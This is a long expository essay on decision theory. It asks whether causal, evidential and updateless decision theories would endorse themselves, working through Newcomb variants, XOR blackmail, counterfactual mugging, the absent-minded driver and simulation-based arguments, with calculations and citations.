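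Cohesive theory has a causal and an evidential version, and an agent that chooses policies can still incur some losses if it compares them by their causal effects. Soares and Fallenstein find that a policy-selecting version of CDT refuses ordinary blackmail, where the blackmailer predicts the agent's response to the threat, but still pays in Retro Blackmail.

### What the failure counts against

If we judge procedures by their causal effects, whether a CDT agent would keep CDT depends on when the predictions are made. An agent that expects only problems whose predictions were made before it chooses a procedure will keep CDT, because two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing in each of them. One problem with a later prediction is enough to make it switch. An agent that could choose its procedure before anyone had gathered information about it would choose to take one box in every ordinary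 Newcomb problem. The causal test counts against CDT as a permanent method for agents that expect new predictions, but it doesn't show that two-boxing is wrong once a prediction has been made.

If we judge procedures by what adopting them indicates, the recommendation at *t* changes. Taking one box in both problems is now worth $1,980,000 and Son-of-CDT only $1,001,000, provided that the choice of procedure remains evidence about the early prediction. Neither CDT nor its successor passes this version of the test. But a causal theorist already rejects the use of such evidence in choosing acts, and has the same reason to reject it in choosing procedures. (Neal's exception, for an agent that may itself be a simulation, applies here too.)

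On the self-effacing view, the test is about which decision method it would be useful to have, so CDT can fail it and still be right about which acts are rational. Those who accept Pettigrew's premise, that an ideal agent may always use the correct theory, will count the failure as a refutation of CDT. But they need a further argument against Son-of-CDT, which passes the test by its own standard even though its followers still pay the retro-blackmailer. A Son-of-CDT agent already follows the policy with the best effects as judged from *t*, so if only its choices affect its payoffs, it will never judge a later modification to be better.

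## Whether evidential decision theory would adopt itself

EDT judges a procedure by the payoff the agent would expect on learning that it had adopted that procedure, so predictions count whether they were made before or after the adoption. In the example with two dates, one Newcomb prediction is made before the agent chooses a procedure and one after. EDT takes one box in both problems. If the agent's choice of procedure is as good a guide to both predictions as its choice of boxes, any procedure that chooses differently in either problem is worth at least $979,000 less by EDT's measure. EDT therefore passes even the strong form of the test here.

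This assumes that the agent gives each option some probability, since EDT can't evaluate an act that the agent is certain it won't perform. Near-certain beliefs can also distort the result. In *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent can take either $1 or $100 and is almost sure that she will take the $1. She thinks she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray disturbed her brain, in which case she would need a $1,000 check-up. Conditional on taking the $100, she loses $900, so under EDT she takes the $1, which confirms her belief about herself. An agent could keep a bad procedure for the same reason if it was convinced that only a malfunction would make it switch. EDT's approval of itself in the example with two dates doesn't depend on such a belief.

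### When the agent can see the million

EDT first clearly fails when both boxes are transparent. A predictor who is right 99% of the time fills the large box if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Before looking, the agent can compare four policies.

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Probability that it is full | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
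| Take only the large box | Take both | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Take only the large box | Take only the large box | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only the large box | 0.01 | $10,010 |

The first and third values are

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 990{,}010$$

$$0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

An EDT agent that sees the million prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. It also takes both if it sees that the large box is empty, so it follows the third policy. If the agent understands EDT, it knows this in advance. EDT now fails even the weak form of the test, because before looking, such an agent would pay up to $979,010 to become one that leaves the $1,000 behind when the large box is full.

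CDT fails only when the prediction is still to come, but EDT can fail even after the prediction has been made. Suppose the predictor filled the boxes a year ago and they have been covered with a cloth since. A causal agent has no reason to change how it will choose, because nothing it does now can affect the contents, but an evidential agent has a reason to change until someone removes the cloth.

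Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure, with the rescue in place of the million and the $1,000 payment in place of the small box. An evidential agent, like a causal one, would not pay once safe in the city, so the driver will probably leave it in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, and suggest that the image of dying in the desert, or the thought of betraying a rescuer, may influence people's intuitions.

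### A letter about termites

A causal theorist can't object to EDT's choice in the transparent boxes case, because CDT makes the same one. The two theories disagree in a case called XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and works out how the homeowner would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay, but not both (the relation logicians call XOR). The letter explains all of this.

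Suppose the letter arrives. If the homeowner pays, the house has no termites and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. She should pay according to EDT, but refuse according to CDT because paying can't affect whether the house has termites.

Before any letter arrives, EDT gives the opposite advice. Let the probability of termites be 1%.

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected loss |
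|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | No letter; she loses nothing | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Her policy affects how often she receives letters but not how often she has termites. A homeowner who uses EDT would therefore pay up to $990 in advance to become someone who refuses.

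The stakes are much higher in the original version of the case, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks it for $100 million on the same terms. A system that would pay has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse. EDT would thus cost the system $99.6 million on average.

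### Paying not to know

Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius both observed that an evidential agent can expect to lose by learning more. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) gives a simple example called Optional Newcomb. The predictor has already filled the opaque box if she expected the agent to end up taking only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. The experimenters will reveal the box's contents before the agent chooses, unless the agent pays them $1 not to.

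If the agent learns what is in the box, it will take both boxes whatever it learns. Conditional on its learning the contents, the box is therefore probably empty, and the game has an expected value of $11,000, assuming 99% accuracy. If the agent pays $1 to remain ignorant, it will take one box and can expect $989,999. EDT recommends paying, and would do so at any price up to $979,000. The same change in preference once the contents are known explains why EDT violates Arntzenius's rule against foreseeable regret. An agent about to take one box knows that, whatever it later finds inside, it will wish it had taken both.

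This seems to conflict with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. In the version given by Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, *h* ranges over the states that matter to the decision and *p* over the possible findings:

$$\sum_p P(p)\, \max_a \sum_h P(h \mid p)\, u(a, h) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_h P(h)\, u(a, h)$$

The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best act given the finding, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. Looking can't do worse, because after any finding the agent could still choose the act it would have chosen otherwise.

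The proof assumes that making the observation doesn't affect the states that determine whether the acts succeed, so the same probabilities appear on both sides. In Optional Newcomb, an evidential agent's probability that the box is full is 0.01 if it looks and 0.99 if it doesn't. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and an agent that pays not to look doesn't contradict it.

Yudkowsky and Soares still find the result alarming. They regard information as a tool, which they think an agent can simply disregard if it expects to be misled. But Ahmed and Salow argue that "look before you leap" is not always good advice, even when there is no predictor. They imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance shows the direction only to within one position on either side, so if the hand is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers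 are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is odd, and vice versa. If bets on "odd" and "even" each cost 60 cents and pay $1, she will buy the losing bet every time she looks first. The example relies on the disputed view that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they have. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false".

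Ahmed and Salow propose a different rule: an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. Looking is one way to do this, but with the transparent boxes the agent could also give instructions to a machine that looks inside and then carries them out. The best instructions are worth $990,010, $10 more than always leaving the small box behind. An evidential agent would use this machine. It objects to looking inside the boxes itself and then choosing by EDT, because it knows it would then take both.

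Isaacs and Levinstein accept a similar excuse for Optional Newcomb, where the $1 prevents a later choice that the agent already considers bad. They think EDT does worse in a case where no later choice is at stake. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will free him if it landed heads or torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if heads, and otherwise flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light flash red in any later round, however the coin landed. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time.

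If John sees red and doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, the flash he sees might be a rigged one, so it is weaker evidence of tails. In one version, the brightness varies so that no two flashes look alike, which avoids a dispute about how to reason when one doesn't know what time it is. Paying then lowers the probability of torture to about 0.867. Under EDT, he should therefore pay if he cares enough about torture compared with a dollar.

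Before the first flash, John's chance of torture is 50% whether he is a payer or not, and payers spend $1.09 on average, so EDT would advise him at that point to be a non-payer. EDT can therefore fail to ratify itself even without an outside predictor, as long as the agent's present choice is evidence about its choices at other times. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that a ratifiability requirement would probably stop John from paying, but they are sceptical of such requirements because these requirements sometimes rule out every option.

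### The procedure EDT would install

Suppose an agent follows EDT until *t* and can then choose a procedure for all its later decisions. It will choose the policy *π* that maximises

$$V_t(\pi) = \sum_s P_t(s \mid \text{adopt } \pi)\, u(\pi, s)$$

*P*<sub>t</sub> is conditioned on everything the agent has observed by *t*, and the successor keeps using *P*<sub>t</sub> whatever it observes later. EDT's successor is therefore updateless about later observations and updateful about those already made. CDT's successor instead treats everything causally settled by *t* as fixed, whether or not the agent had observed it. The table shows what each successor would do on finding a million dollars in the large transparent box, if the predictor made her forecast just before she filled it.

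| When the predictor filled the box | When the agent saw inside | CDT's successor | EDT's successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before *t* | Before *t* | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes |
| Before *t* | After *t* | Takes both boxes | Leaves the $1,000 |
| After *t* | After *t* | Leaves the $1,000 | Leaves the $1,000 |

A homeowner who has already read the predictor's letter by *t* will pay in response to that letter and refuse all later ones. If she could have changed her procedure before opening the envelope, she would have refused the first one too. Once she adopts the successor procedure, she also has no reason to avoid information about the boxes or the termites, because the procedure already specifies the best response to each possible finding, as judged from *t*.

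*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* predicts that a self-modifying EDT agent would make a blanket commitment of this kind. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor rewards agents who would have paid her if a coin had landed the other way. The commitment would cover this case too, if the agent made it before learning how the coin landed. The essay suggests that the resulting agent might be equivalent to an updateless one, and it would be for observations that come after the commitment.

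The essay also describes the modification itself as good news, whether or not the later decisions are good news when the agent carries them out. The agent therefore still manages the news when it chooses its successor. Suppose that before *t* the homeowner receives a different letter, which the predictor sends only if either the house has termites or she will install a procedure that pays the predictor $1,000, but not both. EDT tells her to install that procedure for the same reason it told her to pay. Someone who wanted an updateless agent therefore couldn't rely on building an evidential one and letting it improve itself, because its observations before the modification would affect which procedure it adopted.

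### Whether the cases misdescribe the agent's evidence

Evidentialists have often replied to counterexamples by saying that a self-aware agent would not have the evidence the story gives it. The reply works well for the story in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, concede that this story is unfair to it because the agent has to hold false beliefs about agents like itself, which is much the same reason Demski gives. They recommend that philosophers abandon the example.

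XOR blackmail doesn't require any false beliefs. A homeowner who follows EDT pays whenever she gets a letter, receives letters only when her house is free of termites, and has termites 1% of the time, as she expects. Yudkowsky and Soares, and earlier Soares and Fallenstein, point out that the tickle defence doesn't help. A homeowner with perfect self-knowledge knows that she will pay, so she can infer from the letter that she has no termites. She still pays the $1,000, because EDT doesn't hold that inference fixed when it evaluates refusing. It uses the probability of termites given that she has received the letter and refuses, which is still 1.

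One could try a similar defence for the baseball bets, in which a predictor tells the bettor whether she will win. If she hears that she will lose and knows that she is about to back the Red Sox, she can work out that the Yankees will win. This doesn't change EDT's advice, because losing a bet on the Yankees would still cost her more than losing one on the Red Sox.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement would not stop the homeowner from paying. Whether this is true depends on what the predictor forecasts, as in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor forecasts the homeowner's final decision and ignores any slip in carrying it out. If the homeowner has decided to pay and receives the letter, she has no termites, even if she slips and keeps the money. Refusing would then save her $1,000, so paying is not ratifiable. Refusing is ratifiable, because if she has decided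 to refuse and receives the letter, she has termites whether or not she pays by mistake.

If the predictor instead forecasts what the homeowner will actually do, slips included, the results are reversed. Refusing by mistake would mean termites, and paying by mistake would mean a sound house. This version fits the story better, since the letter is about whether she pays, not what she decides. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about their own case, but Jeffrey's requirement stops EDT from paying in the variant where the predictor forecasts her decision. One-boxers would object that the same requirement recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor forecasts decisions.

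An evidential agent would also refuse if it were certain that it would not pay, since it could not then evaluate paying. Yudkowsky and Soares cite James Joyce's objection that EDT can't be the correct theory of rational choice if it gives good results only after someone else has worked out the best act and convinced the agent that it will choose that act.

An evidentialist has a better version of the reply for the transparent boxes. If the predictor works by simulation, an agent that seems to see a full box may be the simulated one, as in Demski's analysis. If the agent would take both boxes, every round contains one simulated sighting of a full box, but only one round in a hundred contains a real one, so about 99% of these sightings are simulated. An agent that cares about the real winnings therefore has a strong reason to leave the small box. This doesn't help with a predictor who relies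 on the agent's past behaviour, or with a driver who reads faces.

Evidentialists could also accept that EDT would replace itself and still defend it as a standard for judging acts, as some causal theorists do with CDT. They could argue that an agent who sees the million should take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000, and that the agent knew less when it preferred a policy of one-boxing. But this reply weakens the best-known argument for EDT, that one-boxers end up rich, because the agents who get rich when the boxes are transparent are the ones who don't follow EDT.

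In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz argues against Arif Ahmed's use of that argument that comparing winnings is relevant only if the agents all face the same choice. An evidentialist could use this point to dismiss the rich agents at the transparent boxes, who usually saw a full box where EDT's followers saw an empty one. But a two-boxer can then dismiss the rich one-boxers in Newcomb's original problem, whose opaque boxes were usually full. The restriction doesn't help the evidentialist in John's case, because the coin gives payers and non-payers the same chance of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that the comparison there counts against EDT, since those who follow its advice suffer just as often and have less money.

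## How updateless decision theory chooses, and whether the acting agent agrees

An evidential agent wants to change its procedure when it expects to see something that will change its preferences, such as a transparent box with a million dollars in it. Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes that motive, because what the agent sees doesn't change the beliefs it uses to choose.

### Choosing an output by the prior

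Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which treats the agent as an algorithm, *S*, that takes an input *x* (everything the agent remembers and perceives) and returns an output. The world is a program that runs *S* at certain points, and an accurate predictor is part of that program. To forecast the agent's act, she has to work out what *S* returns for a given input, so the output determines both her forecast and the act. The agent considers each possible output, works out how the world would run if *S* returned it, and picks the one with the highest expected utility.

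EDT conditions on the observation and the act. Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, conditions only on the fact that *S* returns that act for that observation:

$$\text{EDT:} \quad \arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid x, a)\, u(w)$$

$$\text{UDT 1.0:} \quad \arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid S(x) = a)\, u(w)$$

Here "arg max" means the act that makes the sum largest, *P* is the prior, and *w* ranges over complete histories of the world, including those in which the agent never observes *x*. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the change as dropping the observations from EDT's formula.

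Whether *S*(*x*) = *a* holds is a mathematical question about an algorithm. The agent can't know the answer before deciding, because working it out is the same thing as deciding. It therefore needs probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't yet settled. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition" would supply them but left open how.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example for UDT is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $100, but only if she predicts that it would have paid her on heads. The agent knows all this and trusts her completely. The coin has landed heads, and she asks for the $10.

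Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times (-10) + 0.5 \times 100 = 45$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen heads, paying is worth −$10 and refusing is still worth nothing. EDT and CDT both refuse at that point. UDT pays, because it continues to use the calculation that gives $45. Dai's essay uses larger sums, $100 and $10,000, with the same result.

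Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If she is right with probability *r*, a payer expects −5 + 50*r* and a refuser expects 50(1 − *r*), so paying is better whenever *r* is above 0.55.

As with the transparent boxes, an evidential agent that regards its choice as evidence about the prediction would commit, at any time before it saw the coin, to paying. According to LessWrong, a causal agent would commit only before the predictor scanned it. A UDT agent doesn't need an opportunity to commit, because it acts as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make.

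Similar cases arise without a predictor or a coin. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Suppose she loses 10 from a theft and another 50 from carrying out the threat. If Bob steals with probability 0.02 from people who retaliate and 0.5 from people who don't, retaliating is the better policy, with an expected loss of 1.2 instead of 5. But once Bob has stolen, retaliating only adds to Alice's loss. Her threat is therefore irrational under standard game theory, but under UDT she should carry it out.

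The obvious objection to paying the mugger is that the coin did land heads, so the agent hands over $10 knowing that it will never receive the $100. UDT does not rest on any fact that this objection overlooks. The acting agent agrees with the plan only because it evaluates its act by the same beliefs used to evaluate the plan, so by UDT's own standard the agreement is trivial. Agreement would be more interesting from an agent that does take account of where it is and what it has seen.

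### When updating makes no difference

UDT and ordinary updating often give the same answer. If the chance of observing *x* doesn't depend on the response to it, the value of returning *a* splits into two parts:

$$P(x)\, E[u \mid x,\, S(x) = a] \;+\; P(\text{not } x)\, E[u \mid \text{not } x,\, S(x) = a]$$

An updateful agent considers only the expectation in the first part. If the second part is the same for every response, the two procedures make the same choice. In counterfactual mugging, the second part varies with the response, because paying on heads raises the payoff on tails, which adds $50 to the average. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, *P*(*x*) also changes, because the response to a full box affects how likely the agent is to see one.

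Dai illustrates the harmless case with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red and is scored on its accuracy. If the first ball is red, a Bayesian gives 4/9 for the second, and so does UDT, although it never revises its prior. Its answer after one red ball affects its score only in the orderings that begin with a red ball, and the second ball is red in 4/9 of those.

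### Two buttons

UDT 1.0 can still do badly because it chooses its response to each observation separately. Suppose two copies of an agent wake up in rooms numbered 1 and 2. Each copy sees its room number and presses a red or a green button. Together they earn $10 if both press green, $5 if both press red, and nothing if they press different colours.

The copy in room 1 chooses *S*(1), the output for its room number. Let *r* be its credence that *S*(2) is red, and suppose it doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about *S*(2). Green is then worth 10(1 − *r*) and red is worth 5*r*, so it presses red if *r* is above 2/3. If *r* is 0.8, for example, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4. The copy in room 2 reasons the same way, so they both press red and earn $5, and each was correct to expect the other to press red.

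LessWrong gives an equivalent example. An agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if a simulated version of it, which sees the coin land the other way, would choose differently. UDT 1.0 may take the $10, depending on its prior.

If an agent were certain that both copies would press the same button, it would compare $10 with $5 and press green. But this certainty wouldn't help in every problem. If the prize required the copies to press different buttons, an agent certain that they always match would think it could never win.

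Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once and then looks up what that policy prescribes for the actual observation:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_w P(w \mid S = \pi)\, u(w), \qquad \text{output } \pi^*(x)$$

The button problem has four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and both copies pick the one that presses green in both rooms. A commenter on Dai's essay had already proposed something similar, that an algorithm given the input *x* should return whatever its creator would have entered for *x* in a giant table of the best outputs for all inputs. The commenter added that this procedure seems reflectively consistent.

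The improvement requires more computation. With two possible acts and 20 possible observations, UDT 1.0 evaluates two options each time it acts, whereas UDT 1.1 compares 1,048,576 policies.

### The absent-minded driver

In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein devised a problem in which the acting agent seems likely to disagree with the best policy, even though there is no predictor. A driver is going home on a road with two exits that look identical, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

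He can't plan to leave at the second exit, because he can't tell which exit he is at. He can only choose a probability *p* of continuing whenever he comes to an exit. The value of that policy before he sets out is

$$U(p) = 4p(1 - p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, where it comes to 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1 and always leaving is worth 0.

Suppose he arrives at an exit and reconsiders. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three. If he divides his credence in proportion to these expected visits, the probability that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5. Under CDT, he compares the effects of his options at this exit alone, assuming he will follow his policy at any other exit.

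| | At the first exit (3/5) | At the second exit (2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue now | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Continuing from the first exit is worth 2 because he will then leave at the second exit with probability 1/3, getting 4 units, and drive on with probability 2/3, getting 1. Exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. This is higher than the plan's value of 4/3 because he is averaging over the exits he visits instead of over whole trips, which double-counts the trips that reach the second exit.

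The tie isn't a coincidence. For any *p*, the advantage of continuing over leaving works out as

$$\frac{4 - 6p}{1 + p}$$

The numerator is the slope of *U*(*p*), and the denominator is the number of exits he expects to visit. At an exit, continuing therefore looks better if a slightly higher *p* would have improved the plan, and leaving looks better if a slightly lower *p* would have. He has no reason to change the plan only when *p* = 2/3, which, like other mixed choices, is ratifiable only in the weak sense.

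This agreement depends on combining the right credences with the right decision theory. Suppose he keeps the credence of 3/5 but reasons evidentially, so that changing *p* now means having changed it at both exits. A new probability *p′* is then worth

$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4p' - 3p'^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3p') = 1.6 + 1.2p' - 1.8p'^2$$

This is highest at 1/3, so he would want to abandon his plan. The calculation counts the second exit twice, once in the credence and once in the effect of the policy. An evidential driver can avoid this double counting by reasoning that he was certain to reach an exit on any trip, so he learns nothing new by reaching one. He then evaluates whole trips as he did before setting out, and keeps his plan of 2/3.

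### Stable policies that are not the best

Game theorists call the driver's problem a decision with imperfect recall, meaning that the agent forgets something it once knew. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, describe two ways a policy can be stable in such problems. Both group together the situations that the agent can't tell apart. A policy is an EDT equilibrium if the agent can't gain by changing what it does throughout one group while keeping the rest of the policy fixed. It is a CDT equilibrium if the agent can't gain by changing its act on a single visit to a group, given that it has the credences the driver used and expects to follow the policy on every other visit.

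Every policy that is best in advance is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, a result Berker and colleagues credit to Oesterheld and Conitzer. An agent following the best policy therefore has no reason to deviate from it under either theory, which answers part of the objection to UDT. If an agent's choices are connected only because it faces the same decision repeatedly, updating on where it might be need not lead it to reject the plan.

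The converse fails in the two-button example. Pressing red in both rooms is an equilibrium of both kinds, since neither copy can gain by switching alone, but it earns half as much as pressing green in both. UDT 1.0 can get stuck there because it chooses the response to one observation given what the agent expects of its other responses, as in an EDT equilibrium.

Removing the room numbers helps an evidential agent. The two copies are then in a single group, and an EDT equilibrium with only one group has to be the best policy, so both copies press green. CDT equilibria remain less demanding. If each copy presses green with probability *g*, they expect to earn

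$$10g^2 + 5(1 - g)^2$$

Always pressing red is still a CDT equilibrium, and so is pressing green with probability 1/3. At that probability the two acts tie for each copy, as they did for the driver, but here the policy earns $3.33 on average, the least of any available policy.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) describes CDT equilibria as policies that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum, meaning that small changes offer no immediate gain. One of its examples is in effect a road with three exits, where leaving at the third is worth 10, driving past all three is worth 1, and leaving earlier is worth nothing. The best policy is to continue with probability 20/27, which is worth about 1.83. But always leaving at the first exit, which is worth nothing, is also a CDT equilibrium, because a driver who continues just once expects to leave at the second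 exit, which is also worth nothing.

Finding the best policy is also much harder than finding a stable one. It is NP-hard in general, so computer scientists don't expect any algorithm to solve every large instance efficiently. Tewolde and colleagues ran several algorithms on 61 problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer finished only on tiny ones. Faster methods that look only for CDT equilibria worked on much larger problems, but they often reached equilibria of different value. An agent with limited computing power might therefore settle on a policy that it has no reason to leave but that UDT 1.1 would never choose.

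### A causal agent that may be the simulation

These results would apply to Newcomb's problem if the predictor's forecast were another occasion on which the agent faces the same decision. Neal treats the forecast this way in arguing that a causal agent should take one box if it may be the predictor's simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far this idea extends by asking when CDT, combined with suitable beliefs about who and where the agent might be, endorses the policy that is best in advance.

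The choice of beliefs matters once the predictor makes mistakes. In one of their examples, the predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. If it lands heads, she fills the box at random. Her predictions are therefore right 75% of the time. Before the toss, the expected value of one-boxing is $750,000, compared with $251,000 for two-boxing.

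An agent facing the boxes has to decide how likely it is to be the simulation. On one view, called halfing, facing the boxes gives it no information about the coin, so it divides a probability of 1/2 for tails between the real agent and the simulated one. It is then the simulation with probability 1/4. On the other view, thirding, it counts expected copies as the absent-minded driver counted exits, and it is the simulation with probability 1/3. A simulated agent gains $1,000,000 for the real one by taking one box, and a real agent loses $1,000. CDT therefore favours one box by

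$$\text{halfing:} \quad \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1{,}000{,}000 - \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1{,}000 = 249{,}250$$

$$\text{thirding:} \quad \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1{,}000{,}000 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1{,}000 \approx 332{,}667$$

The thirding figure is the difference in advance, $499,000, divided by the expected number of copies, 1.5, so it always has the same sign as that difference. The halfing figure can have the opposite sign. For example, if the large prize were $2,500, one-boxing would be worth $1,875 in advance and two-boxing $1,625. Under thirding, one-boxing would still be better by about $167, but under halfing, two-boxing would be better by $125.

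As noted on LessWrong, the same reasoning can lead a causal agent to pay the counterfactual mugger. Suppose the mugger simulates the agent only when the coin lands tails, and the simulated agent seems to see heads. An agent that seems to see heads is then equally likely to be real, in which case paying costs $10, or simulated, in which case paying brings in $100. Paying is worth $45 on average, the same as before the toss.

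Cooper and colleagues generalise this to any part of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. They describe the dependence by a function *F*, which gives the probability of a certain response for each probability *p* with which the agent acts in a certain way. One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in which Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability

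$$F(p) = \tfrac{1}{6} + 2p^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}p^3$$

This is how Theodora would behave if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then, with probability 5/6, did what the majority did, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore treat herself as one of seven possible people, six of whom are simulations. If she believes this and follows CDT, she will endorse cooperating with probability 0.88, which is also the best policy to choose in advance.

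An exact model of this kind, with a fixed number of simulations, exists only if *F* is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. If *F* is merely continuous, models with more and more simulations approximate it increasingly well, and their best policies approach the best policy in the original problem. If *F* has a well-defined slope everywhere, the agent needs only a model that is accurate for small departures from the policy it expects to follow. With such a model, CDT endorses a policy exactly when no small shift towards any act would, to a first approximation, raise the expected utility calculated in advance, and the best policy always meets this condition.

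In the twins' problem, CDT also endorses two bad policies: always defecting, and cooperating with probability 0.36. Dorothea's best policy is worth about 2.19, while always defecting is worth 2.08 and cooperating with probability 0.36 is worth 1.68, the lowest value of any policy. So CDT with the right self-locating beliefs permits the updateless choice but doesn't require it.

### Where the agreement breaks down

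The method fails if the predictor responds abruptly to the agent's policy. Suppose the predictor can read the agent's probability of one-boxing and fills the opaque box only if that probability is at least one half. The best policy is to one-box with a probability of exactly one half, which secures the million and adds $1,000 half the time. CDT endorses that mixture only if the two acts have equal expected value. If the small box held $500 instead, the same policy would still be best, but acts that tied before would no longer tie. The agent could restore the tie only by adjusting its beliefs about where it is to fit the size of the prize, which Cooper and colleagues rule out.

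They prove a more general result about abrupt dependence. There is a problem in which no acceptable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT endorse the best policy. They call a theory acceptable if, under it, the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, believes it can influence what that copy does, and gives no credence to being in situations that never arise.

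Their results also require that each copy can randomise independently. For example, suppose an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes or decline both. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulated agent does not choose, or in a random box if the simulated agent declines both. Agents that can toss separate coins should pick a box at random, for an average gain of 50 cents. If the real and simulated agents always make the same choice, paying for a box always loses $1, and the best policy is to decline. But an agent that expects to decline believes that the $3 is equally likely to be in either box, so it can gain 50 cents on average by taking one. CDT therefore rejects the best policy unless the agent is certain that it is the simulation.

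### A predictor who simulates nobody

The argument from simulation doesn't obviously apply to a predictor who works from the agent's genes or age, because an agent that knows this method also knows that it isn't in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway. Whether an agent might be a certain entity could depend only on how that entity behaves. If so, a perfectly accurate prediction could count as a copy of the agent, even if it is only an entry in the predictor's notebook, because it always matches what the agent does.

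This places a heavy demand on an agent's beliefs about where she is. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma between twins who wear different-coloured shoes, each twin can look down and see which one she is. If she gives no credence to being her sister, she should defect according to CDT. To reach the policy that is best in advance, she has to give some credence to being her sister, even though she can see that she isn't.

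The probabilities also look more like calculating devices than beliefs. Cooper and colleagues analyse a second version of Theodora's problem by two methods. One gives Dorothea a 2/3 probability of being Theodora and the other gives 5/6, yet both endorse the same policy. If she were uncertain who she was, we would expect one of these figures to be wrong. They say they want beliefs that justify good policies, but without a reason to hold these beliefs that doesn't depend on the policies, a causal theorist can call them disguised evidential reasoning.

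A causal theorist may not share Cooper and colleagues' goal, because the policy they try to recover is the best one by evidential standards. When the forecast is based on genes, two-boxing was the better policy from the start by causal standards, so the acting agent already agrees with it.

Others still reason causally but change what the agent controls. In functional decision theory, the agent's choice influences both the prediction and the act, whereas a simulated agent influences only the prediction and a real one only the act. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a causal theory of policies that does not condition on some of what the agent observes. Barnett considers this counterintuitive but necessary for predictions to matter, and a virtue in an agent that has to give others reliable assurances. Both approaches can cover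 a predictor who simulates nobody, but they don't show that an agent who reasons causally from everything it knows would agree with the resulting choice.

### Policy choice in a working program

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an infra-Bayesian agent that chooses policies and tested it on Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be inaccurate. The agent can hold several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and it picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected result across those hypotheses.

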